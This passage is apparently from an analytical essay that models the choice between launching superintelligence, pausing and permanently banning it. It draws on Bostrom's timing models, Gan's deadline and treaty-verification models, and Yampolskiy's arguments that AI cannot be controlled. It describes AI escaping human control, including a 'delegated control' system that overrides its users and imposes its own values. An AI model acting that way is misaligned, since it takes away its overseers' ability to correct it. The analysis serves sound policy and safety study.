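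In the running example, if delay causes no loss, a test that passes 90% of safe systems is worth waiting for only if it catches more than about 23% of unsafe ones. If an unsafe system is worth −1,000, the test has to catch more than 79%. Nobody can measure this rate for superintelligence, because none exists. Researchers could estimate it for existing models by training hidden faults into some of them and asking testers to find the faults without telling them which models have them. They could do this without a pause, but a pause would give them time to improve their tests before they had to use them on more capable models.

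## Estimating what waiting costs and whether a pause would hold

A pause would give researchers time to improve their tests, but about 170,000 people would continue to die each day. Bostrom uses this fact to make the strongest case for going ahead.

### The case for going ahead

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that the average person alive today has 40 years left. If a superintelligence could rejuvenate people, their yearly risk of dying might stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which would give them about 1,400 more years on average. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

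(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true as long as x is below about 97%.

The limit is this high because 1,400 years is 35 times as long as 40. If superintelligence extended average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good.

Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative, since a superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and infections. But the figure assumes that a superintelligence will cure ageing if it doesn't kill people, and that everyone will get the cure. If a small group used the system to rule everyone else, as MacAskill fears, many people might survive the launch without gaining the extra years.

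Few people who want to delay superintelligence want to give it up forever, so it is more useful to compare launching now with launching later than with never launching.

### The best launch date

Bostrom's timing model assumes that safety work steadily lowers the risk of a launch. The best number of years to wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and r measures how fast safety work reduces that chance. If the risk falls by a fraction g of its current value each year, r is −ln(1 − g). The yearly chance of dying is m₀ (1/40, or 2.5%) without superintelligence and m₁ (1/1,400, or about 0.07%) after a successful launch. If the amount in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

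Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls each year by 5% of the previous year's level. Then r is 0.0513, the amount in brackets is 1.57, and the best delay is 8.8 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 32%. Life expectancy with this delay is 774 years, compared with 700 for launching now and 414 for waiting 50 years, when the risk would be below 4%.

Launching at a risk of 32% can make sense because waiting another year would gain no more than it loses. A year of safety work would lower the risk by 1.6 percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and the launch would have had a 68% chance of saving them, so waiting would lose about 1.7 points. The value of an extra year of ordinary life before the launch makes up the small difference.

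The pace of safety work can lengthen or shorten the delay. The table assumes an initial risk of 50% and also shows the effect of discounting, which gives less weight to years of life further in the future.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch | Best delay with 3% discounting | Risk at launch with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 29 years | 37% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 15.3 years | 23% |
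| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% | 7.8 years | 9% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% | 3.9 years | 3% |

Without discounting, the longest delays come at intermediate rates of progress, because waiting is pointless when progress is very slow and soon becomes unnecessary when it is very fast. Discounting lengthens most of the delays because the main benefit of success, centuries of extra life, lies mostly in the distant future, while the danger of dying in the launch is near. In the formula, discounting at rate ρ changes m₀ + r to m₀ + ρ + r.

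If life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, the best delay in the second row falls from 15.3 years to 5.7, because people lose more by waiting. Risk aversion lengthens the delay again. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, which suggests that they value the next 40 years more than the 40 after that. With the medium level of risk aversion that Bostrom takes from studies of health choices, the best delay rises to about 9 years.

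In this example, the leading argument against long delays supports a delay of 6 to 15 years. Bostrom's more detailed models often give shorter delays, partly because they include the late safety windfall.

### What a year of delay loses

Bostrom's constant death rate overstates deaths in the first years of waiting. At 2.5% a year, about 205 million of today's 8.2 billion people would die in the first year. The actual figure is about 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of the population. Most people are still far from old age, so more of the deaths would come later than a constant rate implies.

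The break-even point depends on the death rate at the time of the launch. If the rate among people alive today rose to about 1.1% over the next two decades as they aged, then in the 5% case the best delay without discounting would be a little over 20 years instead of 8.8. The 97% result would not change, because it depends only on how long people have left to live on average.

Death rates also limit how long a safety test is worth waiting for. In the running example, building now is worth 40 and waiting for a perfect test is worth 70. If only people alive today count, and those who die before the launch gain nothing from it, waiting is better as long as fewer than about 43% of them die first. Reaching that share would take 22 years at Bostrom's constant rate, and longer at realistic rates. Waiting for the imperfect test is worth 57, so the limit is 30%, or 14 years at the constant rate.

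A medical breakthrough that did not need superintelligence would mean far fewer deaths during a wait. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for a safer launch with less risk of dying than they now face in 10. Keeping narrow medical AI, as Yampolskiy wants, could therefore reduce deaths during a pause or a ban. But Bostrom doubts that AI short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, since new treatments need long clinical trials. He also warns that such AI might raise death rates by making biological weapons easier to produce, which would be a reason to wait less.

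### Whose interests count

Even people who care only about their own survival should disagree about how long to delay superintelligence, because they have different life expectancies. In the example with a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, the best delay is zero for someone who expects to live 10 more years and about 15 years for someone who expects to live 60 more. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worst-off would usually favor an earlier date, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

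All of these calculations are based on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist or will exist regardless of the choice. The impersonal view also counts future lives whose existence depends on the choice, which changes the answer a great deal.

Bostrom notes that his risk figure can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. Some critics use this to challenge the 97% result. They compare a launch that has a 97% chance of killing everyone with one that is certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and give the rest 1,400 years of life. Both give today's population the same life expectancy, but the second would leave about 250 million survivors, who could have children and rebuild. The critics argue that anyone who cares even slightly about future people should therefore think the first launch is worse. They conclude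 that most people, who would find the second launch monstrous, should not accept the first either.

A defender of Bostrom could answer that killing people is morally different from letting a dangerous technology go ahead. They could add that the model shows only which choice raises life expectancy, and that Bostrom does not claim this makes a 97% risk acceptable. That is a fair defence of the model, but anyone who makes it concedes that the 97% figure is of little help to governments deciding what to do.

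The effect of caring slightly about future people can be large. Let V be the value of humanity's future after the present generation, measured in years of life per person alive today, and suppose for now that it would be the same with or without superintelligence. Launching now is then better than never launching only if x is less than

1,360/(1,400 + V)

If V is zero, the limit is 97%. Suppose humanity would otherwise last a million years at its present size, and a year of a future person's life counts 1% as much as a year of a living person's. Then V is 10,000, and the limit falls to 12%.

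Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a different method to reach a low limit on the extinction risk that a government acting for everyone should accept in return for faster economic growth. Extra consumption is worth less to people who are already rich, and most empirical studies suggest that its value falls quickly enough that wealth can improve a person's well-being only up to a maximum. In one case they consider, a person who consumes C times the subsistence level has a utility of 1 − 1/C. Someone at 10 times subsistence is then at 0.9, and infinite wealth could only raise this to 1, so no amount of growth would justify a risk above 10%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that if the risk cannot be cut to zero, it may be better not to build the technology.

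That conclusion depends on the gain being wealth. Bostrom's main gain is extra years of healthy life, which probably lose their value more slowly than extra money does. But Growiec and Prettner also raise a problem for his comparison with surgery. A heart patient who dies on the operating table may leave children behind, but a failed launch would kill the children too. So humanity may have good reason to accept a lower risk of extinction than individuals accept of their own death.

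Concern for future people is a reason to launch safely, which is different from a reason never to launch. Suppose superintelligence would make humanity's future ten times as valuable, for example by letting people settle other planets. If V is 10,000 when nobody builds it and 100,000 when someone builds it successfully, the highest acceptable risk, compared with never building, rises back to 90%.

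On the impersonal view, a delay loses almost nothing. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk, the risk of extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential. If civilisation could last a billion years, waiting 10 million years would use up 1% of that time, so the wait would be justified if it lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Never building superintelligence could lose most of the future's value. The impersonal view therefore favours a long pause over both an early launch and a permanent ban, unless the future could be nearly as good without superintelligence or the danger would never fall far enough.

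### Balancing the launch against other dangers

On the impersonal view, a long pause loses little only if humanity survives it. In 2021, Damon Binder proposed a rule, which Bostrom cites, for balancing the danger of launching against other threats that an aligned superintelligence could remove, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Under this rule, people should wait while the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a successful launch is greater than the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity, and launch once the two are equal.

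If the launch risk declines at rate r, as in Bostrom's model, and b is the yearly background risk, the best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to

b/(b + r)

When the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, Binder's rule with a background risk of 0.1% a year gives a launch after 64 years, at a risk of 1.9%. For the same case, Bostrom's model gave a launch after 8.8 years, at a risk of 32%. The results differ because Binder's rule counts only the destruction of humanity as a loss, and leaves out the ordinary deaths that dominate Bostrom's calculation.

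The rule's recommendation depends on the background risk, which is hard to estimate. If that risk is 1% a year, the rule recommends launching after 22 years, at a risk of 16%. McAleese (2022) guessed in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that a year of safety research would lower the launch risk by about one percentage point. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural disasters add only about 0.0001 percentage points a year to the background risk. On the impersonal view, the argument for hurrying therefore depends almost entirely on dangers that people create.

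Governments may also apply the rule to their own survival. A government that saw a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed by an enemy would launch superintelligence once its risk fell to 16%, even if the best time for humanity was decades later. Safety research that lowered the risk from 30% to 15% could make the world more dangerous, because that government would stop waiting.

### How long a leader can hold back

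All these calculations assume that one decision-maker can choose the date, but a developer that waits may lose its lead to a less careful rival.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan asks how much safety a leading developer could gain before that happened. Most of the starting figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at almost every cognitive task. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control. If the leader stopped, a rival would need about a year to catch up, so the leader may delay by at most 12 months in total.

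Gan adds a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe, just under 5% for the whole industry. To stay under it, researchers would have to make the final system about 57 times less dangerous than it would be without safety work, which means halving the danger almost six times. At Gan's baseline, each halving takes 2.9 months if the developer uses all its computing for safety, so the work would take about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the baseline, no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

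Gan also describes a plan that meets both if productivity is at least 69% of the baseline. The developer spends the first 12 months only on safety, then follows its original schedule a year late. Its computing capacity quadruples during that year, so the research it had planned takes an eighth of its computing instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. Even at 69% productivity, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. The developer would have to stop serving customers for all 30 months, which few companies would do voluntarily.

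These results assume that what researchers learn from early systems still protects people from later ones. If half of that knowledge stopped working as the systems improved, even the baseline productivity would not be enough. If safety research achieved nothing, some ways of slowing down would increase the danger, because risky systems would be in use for longer. One of Gan's schedules, which limits capability research to 7.7% of computing, would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

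A pause can also come too late. Near the end of the 18 months, the current system is so dangerous that running it while researchers learn adds more risk than the new knowledge removes. Bostrom wants most of the delay at the end, but in Gan's baseline, a year-long pause works best at the very start. If research becomes three times as productive along the way and half of the early knowledge is lost, starting the pause about nine months in works better.

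Gan calls the scenario's magnitudes "judgments, not estimates", so they illustrate how a plan could work and aren't a forecast. The starting risk is also high, and Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%.

### Why an agreement may run out of time

The 12-month deadline exists because the rival keeps working. If both sides stopped, they could wait longer, but each would need a way to catch the other cheating.

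In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), two countries agree to halt capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. One starts six months behind. It would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because at first it gets 81% of its progress from the leader's methods and has less to copy as it gets closer.

The countries' computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project that starts later can move faster. Catching up takes 12 months if the project starts at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts after one year and 5.7 months if it starts after two. After those two years, neither country's AI has improved, but the leader has lost more than half the time it had to discover a secret project and respond.

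An agreement lasts in this model only while there is a level of monitoring, m, that satisfies

ξ/w ≤ m ≤ (C − R)/η

The left side is the least monitoring that would deter a country from cheating, and the right side is the most that either country would pay for. w is the time available to respond, in months. C is what a country gets if both comply, R is what it gets from an open race, and η is the cost of a unit of monitoring. The temptation to cheat is ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)], where T is what a country gets if it gets ahead and the other side doesn't respond.

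In Gan's main example, C is 2.5, R is 1, T is 3.2 and η is 27. With these values, the temptation to cheat is 0.383, each country would pay for at most 0.056 units of monitoring, and the agreement needs a response time of at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months after 18.9 months, and from then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries.

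| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Computing doubles every 3 months, not every 6 | 10.9 |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead would be decisive | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much computing as the leader and copies nothing | Never |
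| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

After 31.8 months, too little of the 36-month pause would remain for a cheat to catch up, so the second row covers almost the whole agreement. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040. On Gan's main assumptions, a five-year agreement would need cheaper monitoring or other extra safeguards to last.

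Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration and says that no evidence guides some of them, so the exact months mean little. The direction of the effect is more reliable: a pause becomes harder to police if computing capacity keeps growing. In the model, if computing stopped growing, the follower's catch-up time would be somewhat longer than 12 months and would not shrink during the pause, so the agreement could continue. Yudkowsky and Soares' proposal to restrict chips as well as training would serve this purpose, although better algorithms could still shorten the catch-up time.

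A government could still break an agreement that holds in Gan's sense. At the lowest level of monitoring that deters cheating, a secret project has only a 32% chance of being caught in time. Governments comply because they would lose too much if caught for the gamble to be worthwhile. A government that cared more about winning than Gan assumes, or thought it was better at hiding a project, might cheat anyway.

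The benefit of the agreement depends on what happens after it ends. Gan calculates that the chance of catastrophe is 80% in a race, and that a 24-month pause by both countries would cut it to 7% if the first country to finish can then remove the danger posed by the other. If it cannot, and the other country finishes its system with its weaker safety work, the chance is 79%, so the pause could achieve very little even if both countries respected it.

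### Hidden projects and cheaper methods

Gan's agreement involves two governments that know about each other. Bostrom lists other ways development might continue during a pause. It could move to countries that refused to join, or into secret programmes run by countries that had signed. In the extreme case, the pause might last until people could build a dangerous system with consumer hardware, and nobody could enforce the pause after that.

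The last of these is mainly a question of time. Suppose that a dangerous system would need 100,000 specialised chips today, enough to fill a large data centre that inspectors could easily find. If better methods halved that number every year, the system would need about 100 chips after 10 years, few enough to hide in an ordinary building, and a single chip after 17. If restrictions on research slowed the halving to once every five years, reaching 100 chips would take 50 years. Nobody knows what the rate would be under a pause, but a pause that covers only large training runs would not stop the methods from improving.

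The harm from a breach depends on who commits it. In the running example, a builder as careful as the original chooser would produce a result worth 40, the same as building now. If all breaches were like that, and delay did no other harm, a failed pause would be no worse than building now. But the people who break a pause are likely to be less careful than those who keep it. If their system had a 60% chance of being unsafe, a breach would be worth −20. Waiting for the perfect test would then be better than building now only if the chance of a breach before the test arrived was below one third.

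For a test five years away, this allows a chance of breach of about 8% a year. Yudkowsky and Soares' plan to wait for researchers with enhanced intelligence could easily last until 2060, which lowers the limit to about 1.2% a year. The longer the research takes, the more reliable enforcement has to be, even though cheaper methods would make enforcement harder over that time.

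## Judging whether later decision-makers should have the choice

A pause could end badly if someone breached it, or if later governments lifted it lawfully and then built an unsafe system. In the running example, the choice to build later was worth 70 only because whoever held it would build a system that passed a perfect test and refuse one that failed.

Supporters of a permanent ban expect later decision-makers to use the choice badly. Some think nobody can ever control a superintelligence, so they see no good way to use the choice. Others think control may be possible, but that governments or companies under pressure would build a superintelligence before they could control it.

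### When fewer options are better

Suppose that later decision-makers would build every safe system, and also a share s of the unsafe ones. Let p be the chance that superintelligence would be unsafe, G the gain from a safe system and L the loss from an unsafe one. If delay does no other harm, leaving them the choice is worth

(1 − p)G − spL

A permanent ban that nobody breaks is worth 0. It is therefore better than leaving the choice open if s is greater than (1 − p)G/(pL). With G at 100, the limits on s are:

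| Chance of being unsafe | Limit if an unsafe system is worth −100 | Limit if it is worth −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | 23% |
| 50% | 100% | 10% |
| 90% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 98% | 2% | 0.2% |

In the top left case, the choice would be worth having even if later governments built every unsafe system. In the bottom right case, it would do more harm than good if they built even one in every 400 unsafe systems. An option can therefore have negative value even if control is possible.

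This is consistent with the earlier proof that learning never makes a chooser worse off, because that proof concerns a single chooser who keeps the same aims and acts sensibly on the evidence.

### The argument that control is impossible

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, asks how humanity could stay safely in control of a superior intelligence while benefiting from it. He illustrates four kinds of control with a self-driving car. Under explicit control, a car told to stop does so immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym because it calculates that exercise would do them good.

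He argues that none of these can guarantee both safety and control. A system under explicit control cannot carry out the order "Disobey!", because obeying the order would mean disobeying it. Under delegated control, the system makes the decisions, so people have already lost control. He expects it to either impose its own values on them or replace them with people who share those values. Implicit and aligned control are compromises that give up some safety and some control.

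He also does not think people could solve the problem by building a second system to supervise the first. The supervisor would have to be at least as intelligent as the system it supervised, so people would need a way to control the supervisor, and so on without end.

Finally, Roman Yampolskiy argues that a superintelligence would keep learning and changing, and hackers would attack it, so its makers would need a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. In the *Roman Yampolskiy* episode of the podcast Into the Impossible, he imagines a system that makes billions of decisions a minute, any of which could kill everyone. Even if the chance of a fatal mistake were one in a billion per decision, there would be a 63% chance of at least one in the first billion decisions, and nobody would get a second attempt. His well-known figure of a 99% chance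 of extinction expresses this claim of impossibility, as he told The Great Simplification, rather than a forecast he calculated.

If he is right, the choice to build later has no good use. Keeping it available is also dangerous, because the engineers, chip factories and research that would let a government lift a pause quickly would also help anyone who wanted to break it.

But Yampolskiy has also said he wants a pause that lasts until someone solves control. "If I'm right and control is unsolvable, that moratorium becomes a permanent ban," he said on Into the Impossible, adding that if he is wrong, he will be happy to enjoy utopia in ten years. An honestly run pause of this kind would be as good as a ban if control is impossible, and better if it is possible. So impossibility alone doesn't explain his later claim that "a pause is not enough". He also needs to show that later decision-makers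 might lift the pause without a solution.

### Zero risk and acceptable risk

Yampolskiy's proof rules out having safety and control together "with 100% certainty". He accepts that people might trade some capability for more control, and that the resulting system could be very beneficial with "only a limited degree of risk".

The paradox also proves less about AI than it first seems to. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) point out in *Impossibility Results in AI* that the same proof applies to any sufficiently complex agent, including a human, and even to self-control. An employee cannot carry out the order "Disobey!" either, yet most employers have enough control over their staff. Yampolskiy answers that people are roughly equal in power, so a group can restrain one dangerous person, but no group could restrain something far more intelligent than all its members. That is a serious reason to expect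 danger, but it depends on a judgement about power that does not follow from the paradox.

Another argument uses Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will always behave as its makers intend. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) replies that developers do not need to judge every possible program. They could build a system from parts they have proved safe, joined in ways that preserve the proof. For example, a filter could check each output and replace any bad one with a harmless one. However, it is difficult to write a filter that recognises everything harmful. The guarantee can also fail when a system acts repeatedly without a fixed stopping point, as AI agents do.

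*The Alignment Trap* (2025) makes the stronger claim that checking whether a system is safe is intractable "even for non-zero error tolerances". The problem is coNP-complete, which means no known method solves every case quickly. But engineers often solve large practical cases of such problems, and developers could choose designs that are easier to check. The paper also argues that safe systems make up a vanishingly small share of all possible ones. That would be decisive if developers picked systems at random, but rare things can be easy to find deliberately. Whole numbers, for example, are easy to find even though they make up a vanishingly small share of the number line.

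*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) compares its result to the law of physics that forbids perpetual motion. Yet it concludes that the question is now "how to operate safely in the presence of irreducible uncontrollability", which makes sense only if some uncontrollable systems are safer than others.

Yampolskiy rejects even a small risk because he believes that when everyone's survival is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". The philosopher Tamlyn Hunt agrees in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, arguing that a superintelligence would find and exploit any gap, however small. Jan Leike, who then led safety research at OpenAI, told Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect but some things are "good enough".

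Leike is right that zero risk is the wrong standard, because humanity faces some risk of extinction even without superintelligence. If nuclear war and engineered pandemics together carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, the chance of extinction within 1,000 years is about 63%. The total stays small if the yearly risk falls fast enough. For example, if a superintelligence carried a 1% risk in its first year and the risk halved every year after that, the total would never exceed about 2%.

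Yampolskiy expects the opposite, because he thinks a system becomes harder to predict as it becomes more capable. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) compares his reasoning on another podcast with that of Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who considers such fears overstated. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. A proof about 100% certainty doesn't settle either question, but research during a pause might help settle them.

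The impossibility arguments therefore show that the risk can never be zero, but not that it can never be acceptably low. Yampolskiy's informal estimate supports a ban better. He told Hunt that safety research might raise the chance of a controllable system from 1% to perhaps 2%. On that estimate, and with a loss of 1,000, even a 0.2% chance that later governments would build an unsafe system is almost enough to make leaving them the choice harmful. Someone who accepts his odds can therefore support a permanent ban without accepting his proof. Someone who puts the chance of control at 50% needs much more evidence that later governments would choose badly to support one.

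### Ulysses and the Sirens

Precommitment means limiting one's own later choices because one expects to choose badly. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. When he hears the song he does beg, and they obey his earlier order.

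Having fewer options can also be better when other people would exploit the extra ones. A robber has little reason to threaten shop staff if the safe has a time lock and a sign says they cannot open it. Similarly, if governments could not lift a ban, companies would have less reason to lobby them, and rivals would have less reason to prepare for a race.

Competition can make a safety test harmful. Fujii and Ishikawa (2013) show in *Quasi-option value under strategic interactions* that information can lead to inefficient results when several players make decisions.

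Suppose two countries could each build superintelligence. A safe system would be worth 100 to the country that built it first and −50 to the other, which would lose power. An unsafe system would be worth −1,000 to both. With a 30% chance of an unsafe system, building has an expected value of −230 for the builder, so neither country builds.

The two countries might instead have the imperfect test from earlier, which passes 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. If a system passes, the first country to build it can expect a small gain, so both will want to be first. Before the test, the expected value is 3 for the country that will win the race and −91.5 for the other. If they are equally likely to win, each can expect about −44, compared with 0 if there were no test. Both would be better off if they had committed beforehand never to build.

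The countries could also escape this trap by agreeing in advance to share the benefits equally. A safe system would then be worth 50 to each, so building after a pass would be a bad bet for both, and neither would want to race. Unlike under a permanent ban, they could still build later if someone invented a better test.

Governments might also be less reckless than the argument assumes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium. One reason, according to Yampolskiy, is that leaders who want to keep power should not build something that would take it from them. Later leaders who understood this would not need a permanent ban to restrain them. But leaders who thought they could control their own system, or who feared losing to a rival, might build superintelligence anyway.

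It is also unclear whether a permanent ban would bind later governments. A government under enough pressure to ignore a failed safety test might also break a treaty. The best reply is that a complete ban is simpler to enforce than a safety standard, because officials cannot quietly weaken it. Yampolskiy complains that AI companies' own safety reports show every model failing its tests, and that the companies release the models anyway. Shortly after he said this, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its test results, so companies do not always ignore bad results, but his worry that standards give way under commercial pressure is reasonable.

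### Why present governments should bind later ones

Ulysses limited his own freedom because he knew the song would impair his judgement. Present governments would be limiting the freedom of later decision-makers, who would know more about AI. The philosopher Jon Elster made the story a standard example in the theory of choice with *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he emphasised that constitutions often bind other people rather than those who write them.

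A supporter of a ban can answer that later governments may know more and still choose worse, because they may be more tempted to build. Ulysses, similarly, learned what the Sirens sounded like only when he could no longer think clearly. No government now has a superintelligence within reach, and none can be sure of winning a race to build one, so a ban may be easier to agree on now than at any later time. This favours binding later governments if the harm from their greater temptation would outweigh the benefit of their greater knowledge.

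Present governments are also under pressure. Some want faster growth or a military advantage. Others face voters who are angry about AI, and could pass a permanent ban in response to anger that later fades. If politicians generally make poor decisions about AI under pressure, that is also a reason not to trust present politicians with a permanent decision.

The story of Ulysses also supports a conditional halt better than a permanent one. His crew, who could not hear the song, untied him from the mast once the ship had passed the island. The equivalent would be a pause that could be ended, under a set condition, by a body whose members would gain little from an early launch. Distrust of later governments therefore justifies a permanent ban only if nobody can create such a body and protect it from pressure.

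In a 2022 paper, Yampolskiy wrote that whatever path people choose, "it should be possible to undo our decision", and he recommended considering "limited moratoriums" and partial bans. That principle is awkward for his present position, because a ban designed to be hard to repeal would not satisfy it. He could fairly reply that building a superintelligence would violate the principle much more seriously.

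### The moral case for leaving the choice open

Thomas Jefferson argued in a 1789 letter to James Madison that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but not bind the next. He calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in a little under 19 years, and concluded that every law should expire after 19 years. By that rule, a ban passed in 2027 would lapse in 2046 unless a new majority renewed it.

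Madison replied that laws which kept expiring would cause constant disputes, and that some benefits to later generations justify binding them. A ban that prevented their extinction would surely qualify. His reply is less persuasive if the ban turns out to be a mistake, because the people it harmed would have had no say in it.

Later decision-makers might also have better moral views. Many people in 1700 saw nothing wrong with slavery, and some present beliefs may look as bad in 2300. The choice about superintelligence depends on unsettled moral questions, such as whether machines could have lives that matter and how much weight future people deserve. In the earlier example, giving future people even a little weight greatly lowered the highest acceptable risk. Anyone who makes a permanent decision now must assume an answer to that question, and later generations cannot correct the decision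 if the answer was wrong.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposes in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity should first reach "existential security", in which the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. Humanity would then begin a "long reflection" to work out what kind of future would be best before taking irreversible steps. Ord also argues that permanently giving up further technological progress would waste humanity's potential. A ban on superintelligence alone would give up much less, particularly if narrow AI continued to improve.

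Ord's proposal is a reason to avoid both an early launch and a permanent ban. But a pause alone would not provide the security he wants to reach first, because nuclear war and a breach of the pause would still be possible. The economist Robin Hanson objects that preventing irreversible steps for so long would take a powerful world government, which might never give up its control. If he is right, later decision-makers could lose many of the choices this effort was meant to preserve.

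So far, we have treated the choice to build as valuable only because later people might use it to get a better result. Some philosophers think that having a choice also matters in itself. Amartya Sen compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving. They may eat equally little, but only the one fasting could have eaten. Similarly, a society that could build superintelligence and decided not to might be better off, in one respect, than one that had no choice.

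Having the choice is probably not valuable enough in itself to justify much danger. Few people, for example, feel much less free because they cannot own nerve gas. If having the choice were worth 5 and an unsafe system −1,000, a 0.5% chance that the choice led to such a system would cancel its value. A handful of governments or companies would also probably make the decision for later generations, leaving everyone else with no more say than under a ban.

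People who oppose a permanent ban because it would take the choice away from later generations should also oppose building superintelligence now. If the launch killed everyone, there would be no later generations to choose. If it succeeded, later generations might be unable to return to a world without superintelligence.

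## Comparing the three courses with numbers

The earlier calculations mostly considered one danger of a pause at a time: that nobody could lift it, that someone would breach it, or that people would die while they waited. A real pause would carry all three dangers at once, so any comparison with going ahead and with a permanent ban must combine them.

The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody knows the true values. The calculation shows which of them matter most and how much each could change before a different course became the best.

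### One formula for a pause and a ban

Never building superintelligence is worth 0, as before. A pause can end in three ways:

- It becomes permanent, with probability h, and is worth 0.
- Someone breaches it, with probability k, and the result is worth W.
- Otherwise a safety test arrives and a government makes an informed choice, which is worth I on average.

If the delay costs c, the pause is worth

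(1 − h − k)I + kW − c

A permanent ban that someone breaches with probability b is worth bW.

### A moderate loss

In the running example, a safe system is worth 100, an unsafe one is worth −100, and there is a 30% chance that the system is unsafe. On average, building now is worth 40, and choosing after the perfect test is worth 70.

Suppose a pause has a 20% chance of becoming permanent and a 10% chance of being breached. Suppose also that whoever breaches it builds a system with a 40% chance of being unsafe, which makes a breach worth 20. The pause is then worth 0.7 × 70 + 0.1 × 20 − c, or 51 − c, where c is the value lost to delay. It is better than building now if c is less than 11.

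That margin comes entirely from learning. A pause in which people learned nothing would be worth 0.7 × 40 + 0.1 × 20 = 30, which is 10 less than building now. Learning adds 0.7 × 30 = 21. In Traeger's terms, the dangers of entrenchment and breach cut the simple option value from 40 to 30 and the quasi-option value from 30 to 21.

If the chance of entrenchment is 40% instead of 20%, the pause is worth only 37 − c, so building now is better even if the delay costs nothing. The break-even chance of entrenchment is

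h = 1 − k − (N + c − kW)/I

where N is the value of building now. This gives about 36% if the delay costs nothing and 29% if it costs 5. The record of earlier halts is consistent with chances on either side of both figures.

With the imperfect test, an informed choice is worth 57 and the pause is worth 41.9 − c, barely more than building now. The break-even chance of entrenchment drops to 23%. With entrenchment and breaches, a test that passes 90% of safe systems must catch more than about 71% of unsafe ones to be worth waiting for, up from about 23% without them. A pause that is hard to lift and easy to breach therefore needs much better safety research to justify it.

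### A loss ten times as large

Now suppose that an unsafe system is worth −1,000, so building now is worth −230. Suppose also that a breach is worth −300, which corresponds to a 36% chance that the system is unsafe.

With the perfect test and the original chances of entrenchment and breach, the pause is worth 49 − 30 − c, or 19 − c, where c is the loss from delay. This is far better than building now, so the closer comparison is with a permanent ban. If someone is as likely to breach the ban as the pause, the ban is worth −30 and the pause is clearly better. If nobody would ever breach the ban, it is worth 0, and the pause is better only if c is less than 19.

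If the chance that someone breaches the pause doubles to 20%, the value of the pause falls to −18 − c, where c is the loss from delay. A ban that nobody breaches is then better than the pause, however small c is.

| Unsafe system worth | Pause | Build now | Value of the pause | Ban breached as often | Ban never breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | Perfect test, h = 0.2, k = 0.1 | 40 | 51 − c | 2 | 0 |
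| −100 | Perfect test, h = 0.4, k = 0.1 | 40 | 37 − c | 2 | 0 |
| −100 | Imperfect test, h = 0.2, k = 0.1 | 40 | 41.9 − c | 2 | 0 |
| −1,000 | Perfect test, h = 0.2, k = 0.1 | −230 | 19 − c | −30 | 0 |
| −1,000 | Perfect test, h = 0.2, k = 0.2 | −230 | −18 − c | −60 | 0 |
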